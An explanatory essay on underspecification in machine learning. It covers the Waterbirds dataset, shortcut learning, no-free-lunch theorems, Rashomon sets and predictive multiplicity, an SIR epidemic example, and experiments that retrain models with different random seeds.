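# Underspecified learning problems and the human expectations that define success in machine learning

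## What a learning problem states and what it leaves out

Machine learning makes software from examples. To sort photographs, a developer collects correctly labeled pictures and runs a procedure that searches for a model, a rule that reproduces the labels. Before the search, the developer must state a *learning problem*, which consists of the data, the candidate models, the objective that scores them and the evaluation that the chosen model must pass. A learning problem is *underspecified* when solutions meet its stated criteria equally well but differ in ways people care about. People then rely on *expectations*, the properties they require of a successful model whether or not anyone has written them down.

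### A bird classifier that relies on the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset, Waterbirds, that makes the difficulty easy to see. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each picture is labeled "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

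The team trained a standard image-recognition network until it labelled every training picture correctly. They then gave it a *held-out test*, an evaluation on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data, so the test had the same lopsided mix of birds and backgrounds. The network's accuracy was 97.3% overall, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

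A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would score 95% on that held-out test, so 97.3% is much weaker evidence of bird recognition than it sounds. The same rule would get every mismatched picture wrong, so the network evidently made some use of the bird. It also used the background, which nobody wanted. Sagawa and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to minimise its error on the worst combination instead of its average error. It scored 97.4% on the held-out test and 76.9% on the worst combination. The two networks differ by only a tenth of a point in held-out accuracy, so a developer comparing them on that measure alone would have had little reason to prefer the second.

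### From goal to published claim

The dataset's makers skewed it on purpose, but people leave something unsaid at every step of setting up a learning problem. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, describe roughly these steps: researchers form a goal, collect data, fix a set of candidate models, choose an objective and a method of searching for the model that does best on it, evaluate the winner, and publish a claim. The *pipeline* is the part of this process that turns training data into a trained and validated model.

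People usually state goals in a form that no algorithm can use. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. Databases don't record who is "good", so the employer may instead predict sales figures, which become a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that serves as the training target in place of the thing people care about. During six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas watched people negotiate translations of this kind, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. Waterbirds involved a similar translation, because its makers wanted a model that recognises birds and concluded that it should ignore backgrounds. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that this is an assumption. A birdwatcher, for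 example, would treat a lake as good evidence of what kind of bird they were seeing.

A learning problem usually doesn't specify the population that its data represent. Researchers often reuse datasets that others gathered from the web, and Hullman and colleagues observe that these datasets are seldom described in enough detail for anyone to draw a second sample. Developers still assume that the model will receive similar examples in use. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a *distribution shift*.

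The choice of candidate models also carries expectations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People go by shape, but the network went by position, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the researchers moved the objects. The network was fully connected, which means it treated each position in the image separately. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have relied on position. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes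 it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Here the bias came with the choice of a fully connected network, which has no obvious connection to stars or moons.

Geirhos and colleagues call the position rule a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts well on the benchmark (the standard dataset and score by which a field compares models) but is not the rule people meant the model to learn. They picture the possible rules as nested sets. Only some rules fit the training data, only some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of those keep working when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when the data differ in this way. On this account, the network does generalise, but in a way nobody intended.

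An objective determines which mistakes matter, often without anyone having decided which ones should. Average error counts every picture the same, so a network could mislabel all 56 waterbirds on land and lose about 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy. Someone who thinks performance on those birds should count as much as performance on the rest has an expectation that the average does not reflect. For chatbots, the training objective may itself be a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgements to score outputs, so the expectations it reflects are those of the judges.

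A held-out test can miss these problems because it shares the skew of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues built a balanced test set, with each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so that they could reliably measure accuracy on the rare combinations. They then reweighted the results to the training mix to get their 97.3%. Their breakdown by combination is a *stress test*, an evaluation built to check one stated expectation that the held-out test does not check. Designing this one required someone to suspect first that the model might rely on the background.

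Finally, when researchers state their claim, they tend to name the ability and leave out the conditions. Hullman and colleagues give the example of "reading comprehension", a label for tasks that a model may have completed without using the text it was meant to read. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and audits of machine learning benchmarks have often found it lacking.

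### The thesis and where it came from

Hullman and colleagues group these omissions under one definition. They call a learning problem underspecified when some part of it "has not been formalized to an extent that allows it to be solved". To *formalise* an expectation is to state it precisely enough that someone can test or optimise it. They hold that human expectations have defined success in learning only implicitly, and that "innovations are often driven by making these expectations explicit". The second bird network is a small example. Its makers turned the expectation that "the background should not matter" into a goal that a computer could work on, "minimise the largest of the four combinations' errors".

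Taken literally, the definition does not quite fit Waterbirds. The original problem was solvable, and the first network solved it, but it did not solve the problem people had in mind. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) avoids this difficulty by defining underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

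Geirhos and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. They hold that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people resort to learning from examples. If they are right, nobody can make all their expectations explicit at once, and the thesis has to be about stating them one property at a time, usually after a failure has drawn attention to it. The literature on "spurious correlations", meaning patterns that a model should not have used, suggests that people have done little of this work. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that 12 relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Far more often, researchers objected that a pattern would not carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80) or was not what a human would use (53), and some papers included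 more than one of these objections. The objections reflect four different expectations, and a pattern can violate one while satisfying another.

Hullman and colleagues reached their thesis by comparing machine learning with social psychology, where many published findings did not hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. Psychologists, they argue, often leave the target population unstated, so they present a study of university students as a finding about "people". Many hypotheses predict only the direction of an effect, so almost any positive result supports them, while a critic must provide evidence that there is no effect. Similarly, a typical machine learning paper reports that a new method reached some accuracy on a benchmark, and new data cannot contradict the report because nobody specified the population that the benchmark represents. Hullman and colleagues do see one advantage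 for machine learning, which is that its researchers admire people who cleverly redefine a problem to get around a weakness.

The same reasoning applies to experiments on people. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that found flaws in decisions people made with the help of AI predictions. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision. When participants have to guess how they will be scored, a poor score may only mean that their guess differed from the researchers' scoring rule.

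### Four gaps that look alike

People use "underspecified" loosely for several kinds of mismatch, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes many models fit equally well and the pipeline returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reserve the word "underspecification" for this case and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The models that a pipeline could return with near-identical held-out performance make up its *set of equally good models*, or Rashomon set. A good model may well be among them, but the held-out test cannot identify it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a pure example, a version of Waterbirds in which no training picture shows a bird against a mismatched background.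 Bird and background then predict the label equally well, so nothing in the training data favours relying on the bird.

In other cases, relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the image of the lesion might lack, so the most accurate model on those data had to use it. Retrained copies of this network would likely all share the defect, whereas copies from the pipelines that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecified should differ from one another. Fixing the ink problem requires changing the data or the objective, because choosing more carefully among equally good models does not help. The original Waterbirds falls between the two cases, since the bird always determines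 the label but the background is a very easy hint to learn.

Proxy labels cause a different problem, because a model can accurately predict the wrong quantity, even for the expected reasons. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that software American health systems used to select patients for extra care predicted the cost of their treatment rather than how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. A held-out test on cost cannot reveal this, however large it is, because the test data also use cost in place of illness.

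The remaining gap appears after training, when someone asks a finished model for something but leaves out part of the request. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied written instructions to language models. In their example, the developer of a travel adviser specifies its tone and forbids bookings but never mentions visas. In 41.1% of cases, the models they tested almost always met a requirement that the instructions omitted. The developer has the missing information but hasn't written it down, so better training data would at most help the model guess it.

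### An observation that needs testing

Hullman and colleagues offered their thesis as an observation. They drew on hundreds of papers for the comparison with psychology, but their only example of the link between stated expectations and innovation was adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to tiny deliberate changes in its input. They did not count innovations or examine how many came from larger datasets or faster hardware without a new expectation, so their word "often" leaves the frequency of the link unclear.

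The thesis also combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that underspecification is common in practice, which would be false if models from the same pipeline behaved similarly wherever people compared them. The second is that benchmarks carry unstated expectations, so people take a high score to imply more than the test checked. The third, and boldest, is that stating expectations produces better methods. A method's success on the stress test that inspired it is weak evidence for this third claim, because developers can fit a method to a stress test as easily as to any other benchmark. The evidence would be stronger if the method also improved results that its developers weren't targeting.

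Hullman and colleagues end their argument by asking which mismatches between human expectations and model behaviour, if any, will remain however the learning problem is redefined. They call this perhaps the most important question for the field. Expectations that nobody can state precisely are one candidate. Another is expectations on which people disagree, since a developer who writes one side's view into the objective closes the gap only for that side.

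## Theory: why training data cannot single out the model people want

Nearly all the training pictures in Waterbirds fit a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds equally well. A better dataset would separate these two rules, but any finite set of examples fits many rules, as philosophers knew before machine learning was a field. The learner therefore needs some other basis for choosing among them.

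Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version in 1954, now called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green too. Goodman then defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, and someone who extends that pattern will expect emeralds first examined after the date to be blue. Assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't settle which prediction to make, because both continue a pattern that has held without exception. People prefer "green" automatically, but the emeralds examined so far don't require that preference.

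The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar point about learning programs in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose a program considers every possible yes-or-no rule and discards those that contradict an example. For any input the program hasn't seen, each remaining rule can be paired with another that differs from it only on that input. Half the remaining rules therefore label the input "yes" and half label it "no", so the program can label only the inputs in its examples. To predict the labels of new inputs, it needs an inductive bias, which Mitchell simply called a bias.

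### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an example small enough to write out in full. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The two untried kinds are both hot and bright, but one is smelly and the other odourless. Four of the 256 rules fit this experience, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. The table gives the share of untried bowls that each prediction gets wrong.

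| Prediction | If neither is tasty | If only the smelly one is | If only the odourless one is | If both are | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Only the smelly one is | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the odourless one is | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

After six of the eight bowls turn out bad, most people would predict that the last two are bad as well. Predicting that both are good gives the same average error across the four possible outcomes. Tasting a seventh bowl still leaves two rules that fit the data, and they disagree about the eighth. The problem grows with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 kinds of input, so a million different labelled examples would still leave 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to label the rest.

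David Wolpert proved a general version, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in the 1990s. It applies to any finite collection of inputs and any training set that doesn't cover all of them. If only errors on inputs outside the training set count, and they are averaged over all possible labelings of the inputs, weighted equally, then every learning method has an expected error of one half. This includes cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between methods by their accuracy on examples kept out of training, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method with the worst accuracy. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares two scientists who choose differently from the same set of learning algorithms, and concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

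### Guarantees that depend on the candidate models

The theorem depends heavily on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that the label of every unseen input is a coin flip, whatever the learner has seen so far. Rao and colleagues observed in 1995 that this describes a random universe in which nobody can learn anything, so all methods do equally badly. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has not justified the equal ones.

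They keep a weaker theorem that needs no averaging. For any method that takes in data and nothing else, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such method does well. Every method of this kind therefore has an inductive bias, and sometimes the bias will be the wrong one. They deny, however, that this leaves all algorithms equally unjustified, because many standard algorithms take a second input. The developer supplies a set of candidate rules along with the data, and the algorithm picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. If there are |F| candidates and n examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

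√( ln |F| / 2n ).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points for any distribution. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the most errors would come just as close to the worst candidate. So, given a set of candidates, there is a sound reason to minimise errors rather than maximise them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the guarantee doesn't justify the choice of candidates or the assumption that future examples will come from the same distribution. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they argue that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but no single general assumption has to support them all. The assumptions are local, and people have to defend them case by case. This fits the more modest reading of Hullman and colleagues' thesis, in which people make their expectations explicit one property at a time.

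For underspecified problems, though, the guarantee has a more basic limitation. It ensures only that the chosen rule will have nearly the lowest average error, and several very different rules may meet that description. If a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds have average errors a tenth of a point apart, the algorithm can return either one and still satisfy the guarantee. The formula is also uninformative for large networks. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Even with a million examples, the formula then allows an excess error of 333%, which rules nothing out because error cannot exceed 100%.

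### The appeal to simplicity

Large networks nevertheless predict well on held-out tests. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure the simplicity of a dataset by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. Almost all conceivable datasets are complex. At most one in 512 possible sequences of yes-or-no labels of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the sequence itself. Wolpert's equal weights therefore go almost entirely to worlds with no pattern to find.

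The labels in real datasets, however, are usually not random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels of various datasets, then measured the total space needed to store each compressed network and the corrections for its mistakes. For most of the datasets, this was much less than the space needed to list the labels directly, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

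They also found that networks favour simple patterns. They turned tables of figures, such as airline delays, into small pictures and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted well, although neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special connection. Even untrained language models with random parameters produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones. A learner with this preference would predict that neither of the untried bowls is tasty, since "no bowl is tasty" is the shortest of the four rules. In a world where shorter rules are more likely to be true, it would be right more than half the time.

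The preference also restores the guarantee, because the bound from Goldblum and colleagues depends on the length of the chosen rule's description instead of the number of candidates. If a rule learned from a million examples compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 99% probability its true error is at most about six percentage points above its training error, however many other rules the network could have expressed.

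This is a convincing answer to Wolpert, but it doesn't address the problem illustrated by Waterbirds, because the improved guarantee still concerns average error on the distribution that supplied the examples. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish a learning problem on which a method generalises poorly from a trained model's failure on shifted or adversarial inputs.

Simplicity can even favour a shortcut. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) used collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. An ordinarily trained network relied on a few pixels of the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, when a person might well have wanted it to recognise the truck in another corner.

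Goodman's riddle shows that simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a rule. Someone who grew up with the word "grue" would need a long definition to explain "green". Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters when comparing a real dataset with random noise, but it can change which of two rules of similar length is simpler.

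### The set of equally good models

Statisticians found the same ambiguity in practice. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories. A statistician who wants the best five-variable equation from 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to try, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the best fit. In Breiman's example, one equation uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22. They predict about equally well but share no variables, so they give quite different accounts of what matters. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with different random starting values, and obtained 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

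Breiman used the Rashomon effect to criticize statisticians who assume a particular form for the process behind their data, fit a model of that form, and then draw conclusions about nature from it. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the effect implies that these statisticians would not be able to determine which model generated the data.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of equally good models, or Rashomon set, as

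{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

Here F is the set of candidate models, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data (how wrong its predictions are), f̂ is the candidate with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance, the extra loss allowed. In the oatmeal example, a tolerance of zero admits only the four rules that fit all six tastings, while a tolerance that allows up to one mistake in six admits 28.

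D'Amour and colleagues define a slightly different set, F*, as the models that have low loss on new data and that the pipeline could return. F* excludes a model that memorised the training examples but did badly on new ones, though Semenova and colleagues' set could include it. F* also excludes any model that the training procedure would never find. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified only if it can return many models in F*. A pipeline that returned the same model whatever its random starting values would therefore not count as underspecified, even if many other models fitted equally well and the one it returned was wrong.

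Two equally good models may give identical predictions and differ only in the features they use, or their predictions may conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies the second situation, which it calls *predictive multiplicity*. Its example has 100 cases described by two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each combination. A case is positive if it has exactly one of the two features. A linear rule, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot label all four groups correctly. Four linear rules each get three groups right, and each fails on a different group. All four rules are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree on half the cases, and all four do not agree on any case.

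Marx and colleagues turn these two observations into measures. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer swapped the chosen model for one equally good rival. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases whose prediction would change under at least one such rival. In the example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

Accuracy limits discrepancy because, when there are only two possible labels, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it. Their rate of disagreement on a dataset therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the error of the best model plus the tolerance. The two bird networks had held-out errors of 2.7% and 2.6%, so they disagreed on at most 5.3% of the held-out mix. But pictures with mismatched backgrounds made up only 5% of that mix, so the networks could have disagreed on every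 one of them. The 5.3% limit also doesn't apply to data with a different mix.

The limit is loose when outcomes are harder to predict. Marx and colleagues studied records of American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting who will reoffend. They used an exact search over linear models, so their figures don't depend on which alternative models they trained. An alternative only 1% less accurate than the best model gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the people, and 44% of the people had a prediction that depended on the choice of model. These conflicts occurred on the training data itself, so distribution shift can't explain them. A defendant in the 44% could reasonably ask why the developer chose one model over another, and a slight advantage in accuracy would be a weak justification.

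Models that make the same yes-or-no predictions can also disagree about risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that agree on every yes-or-no prediction, though one estimates one person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Anyone who uses the risk estimate itself, for instance to set an insurance premium, would treat that person very differently depending on the model.

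Semenova and colleagues see a large set of equally good models as an opportunity, since it may include models that are also fair, or simple enough for a person to check. Suppose that one in a hundred models in some large class is accurate, and that simplicity has nothing to do with accuracy. By their reasoning, a collection of about 460 simple models from that class would then contain at least one accurate model with 99% probability. They admit that treating the simple models as a random sample is artificial, but the argument explains how a developer could impose a further requirement without losing any accuracy. If the set of equally good models is small, meeting a newly stated expectation is more likely to reduce accuracy.

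### How large is the ambiguity?

Semenova and colleagues propose measuring how underspecified a problem is by its *Rashomon ratio*, the volume of the set of good models divided by the volume of the set of all candidates. When the candidates are finite and equally weighted, this is the number of good models divided by the number of candidates. For the oatmeal problem, it is 4/256, or about 1.6%.

Teney and colleagues adapt the ratio to distribution shift. Their *degree of underspecification* is

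vol(H′) / vol(H),

where H is the set of candidate models and H′ is the largest subset that meets three conditions. Every model in H′ must have a low error on the training data and a low error on the validation data, and any two models in H′ must almost always disagree on data from outside the training distribution.

Volumes are hard to compute even without the last condition. Semenova and colleagues have an exact formula for linear regression. For most other models, they draw candidates at random and count how many are good. This is infeasible for a large network, because randomly set parameters almost never produce a good model. The volume also depends on how one weights the candidates, and no weighting is neutral. Semenova and colleagues call the set "practically unmeasurable" when it is defined by true error instead of training error, since nobody has access to the full distribution.

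Teney and colleagues' version also requires someone to say which unfamiliar inputs count. Most possible grids of coloured pixels look like static, and it doesn't matter if two image classifiers disagree about them. The definition therefore covers only inputs that resemble natural data, which occupy a small region (the *data manifold*) of the space of possible inputs. Researchers have to estimate this region from examples, which ideally include the kinds of shift they expect. So the measure of underspecification depends on people's expectations about where the model will be used.

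Taken literally, the disagreement condition also limits H′ to at most two models when there are only two labels, because at least two of any three models must agree on any given input. In the oatmeal problem, if the untried bowls are the shifted data, four rules fit the tastings but H′ holds only a pair of opposites, such as "neither is tasty" and "both are tasty". The models people actually train are continuously adjustable, and a set of two such models has no volume, so the ratio would be zero however ambiguous the problem was. The definition is more useful as a description of what one would like to measure than as a formula.

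In practice, Teney and colleagues count models instead. They train several at once, penalizing them for relying on the same features, and suggest that the number of models that still learn the task indicates the degree of underspecification. They leave validating this count properly to future work. Their formal analysis more firmly supports the conclusion that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot use scores on validation data from the training distribution to find the model in H′ that will do best after a shift. All the models in H′ do well on that data by definition.

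### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which the whole ambiguity comes down to two numbers. A standard model of epidemics divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and describes how the three groups change over time:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The transmission rate β measures how readily infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with these equations and then estimated β and D from the number of infections in its early stages. The candidate models therefore included the exact one that generated the data, which is never the case in real forecasting.

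Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only this difference. A rate of 0.1 a day could come from β = 0.2 and D = 10 (0.2 − 0.1) or from β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5). Infections double about every seven days under either pair, so a test on held-out days from the same period would not distinguish between them.

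The forecasts part company once the disease begins to run out of people to infect. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/(βD). The product βD is the number of people whom a typical case infects at the start. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

1 − (1 + ln βD) / (βD).

| | β = 0.2, D = 10 days | β = 0.6, D = 2 days |
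|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| People infected by a typical early case (βD) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| Share infected by the end | about 80% | about 31% |

In a city of a million people, one forecast has 153,000 infected at the same time and the other about 15,000. A hospital planner could not use the early data to decide which to believe. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started, which programmers normally choose for convenience. When they drew the starting values from a different distribution, they got a different spread of forecasts.

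Learning theory's guarantee does not help the planner either, even though the candidates include the truth and the fitting procedure minimises error. More counts from the same early weeks would mostly make the estimate of the growth rate more precise. The planner also needs evidence from outside the counts. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for ten days, then β must be 0.1 + 1/10 = 0.2, which determines the forecast. Epidemiologists use data on the course of infection in patients to constrain D and data on people's contacts to constrain β.

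The information missing in this case was the length of the infectious period, which someone can measure. Waterbirds lacked the requirement that a bird classifier ignore the background, and someone has to decide on that because measurement can't supply it.

### Equal held-out error, different weaknesses

Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the examples exactly. Training returns just one of them, which may not be the one people want. Suppose a model for recognizing birds computes w₁ × (bird score) + w₂ × (background score), and the two scores are equal in every training picture. All weights that add up to 1 then make the same predictions on the training data. A common way to break the tie, which ignores what the scores represent, is to take the weights with the smallest sum of squares, ½ and ½. When a picture has a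 bird score of +1 and a background score of −1, the two cancel and the model outputs 0, whereas weights of 1 and 0 would have given the right answer.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a larger version of this situation, a *random-feature model*. It is a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

in which the numbers in W are random and training never changes them. Training adjusts only θ, the weights that combine the hidden units into a prediction, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The true relationship between inputs and outputs is linear. When there are at least as many hidden units as training examples, the network can fit every example exactly, and training picks the θ with the smallest sum of squares. The one remaining source of variation is the random draw of W.

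D'Amour and colleagues worked out what happens as the network and the dataset both become very large. Two networks with independently drawn W have indistinguishable held-out errors, but the functions they compute are about as different as two functions with that error can be, so their mistakes have little in common. D'Amour and colleagues then considered a shift that adds the same vector to every test input. They used one network's W to choose the vector, which is small compared with the inputs. The shift roughly tripled that network's error and had very little effect on the other's. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs agreed with the calculation.

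Every network of this kind has a direction in which a small shift does it great harm, and that direction depends on random numbers that nobody thought about. The held-out test cannot reveal this weakness because it contains no such shift. But the same shift did hardly any damage to the second network, for which it was an arbitrary vector. This suggests that the shift was harmful because it was chosen for a particular network, and the threefold increase required an opponent who knew that network's weights.

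### How often the ambiguity matters

These arguments show that equally accurate models can differ, but they do not establish how often the models people actually train differ noticeably. Such differences could be very rare, because training does not draw evenly from the set of equally good models. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a network's design makes solutions that generalise well easier to reach, because they take up more of the parameter space. If that also holds for behaviour on shifted data, repeated runs of a pipeline might keep producing much the same model, good or bad. Teney and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy cannot be relied on to choose a model for shifted data, but they allow that it may still be a useful heuristic because real data have some inherent structure. They add that researchers do not yet understand where the heuristic stops working.

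It also matters whether inputs on which the models differ ever occur. An unchecked epidemic always reaches the stage at which the two forecasts diverge, so the ambiguity is certain to matter there. For the random-feature networks, there is no particular reason to expect the data to shift in the one direction that would hurt performance. Most applications presumably fall between these cases, and finding out where requires training the models and comparing them.

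## Experiments that retrain one model many times

Every training run involves arbitrary choices. One is the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. If a pipeline fully determined the behaviour people wanted, changing the seed would leave that behaviour unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues tested this idea in a paper released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022. They trained the same model several times, changing only the seed or a similarly arbitrary choice, and confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out scores. Then they compared the models on stress tests.

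If the copies differ on a stress test, the tested behaviour depends on random variation in the training pipeline. A failure that all the copies share, such as reliance on surgical ink, probably has another cause.

The experiments used three kinds of stress test. Stratified tests split a test set into subgroups and compare accuracy across them, as in the breakdown of Waterbirds by bird and background. Shifted tests measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as photographs with simulated snow. Contrastive tests use matched pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, such as "a man" and "a woman", to check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

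Any two models will score slightly differently on a finite test, so some variation between the copies is expected. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether the copies' scores varied more on the stress test than on the held-out test, whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, and whether the differences were too systematic to be due to chance.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

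In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. On the held-out test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Held-out accuracy did not clearly predict accuracy on altered photographs, nor did accuracy on one kind of alteration clearly predict accuracy on another. With 50 models, though, correlations weaker than about 0.28 could not have been distinguished from chance.

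Most of the failure on pixelated photographs was common to all 50 copies. Pixelation lowered their average accuracy by about 56 points, to 19.7%, while the choice of seed changed a copy's accuracy by a few points either way. D'Amour and colleagues would reply that changing the seed is a very mild intervention, which can detect underspecification but underestimates its extent. They conjecture that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the optimisation method, would reveal a much larger set of equally good models.

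Average accuracy can also hide disagreement. On ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the pictures. The figure was 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet is expected, because the copies were right only 26% of the time and there are many ways to be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would vary if errors fell randomly among the copies. Chance would produce the spread they saw on ImageNet about one time in five, and the spread on ObjectNet about one time in 500. They present these p-values as descriptive statistics rather than formal tests.

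### Cameras, skin types and hospital routines

The medical experiments matter more in practice, but their samples are smaller. In one, D'Amour and colleagues produced ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They *fine-tuned* each copy from the same general-purpose network, which means they trained it further on the medical task. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies varied more in how well they separated diseased from healthy eyes. Only 287 test images came from that camera, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but the team found that the smaller sample probably didn't explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). They also plotted two copies' predicted risks against how often disease was present. The plots were nearly identical for the four familiar cameras and clearly different for the new one.

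The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but smaller groups always produce noisier figures. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the pictures to see how much accuracy would vary in random groups of the same sizes. Of the four skin types they tested, only type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale varied more than the shuffling would usually produce (p = 0.03, 798 images). Four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low by luck. The team calls these results exploratory. D'Amour and Heller add that both imaging models came from research pipelines that preceded any medical product, and that medical reporting guidelines already call for testing on outside data.

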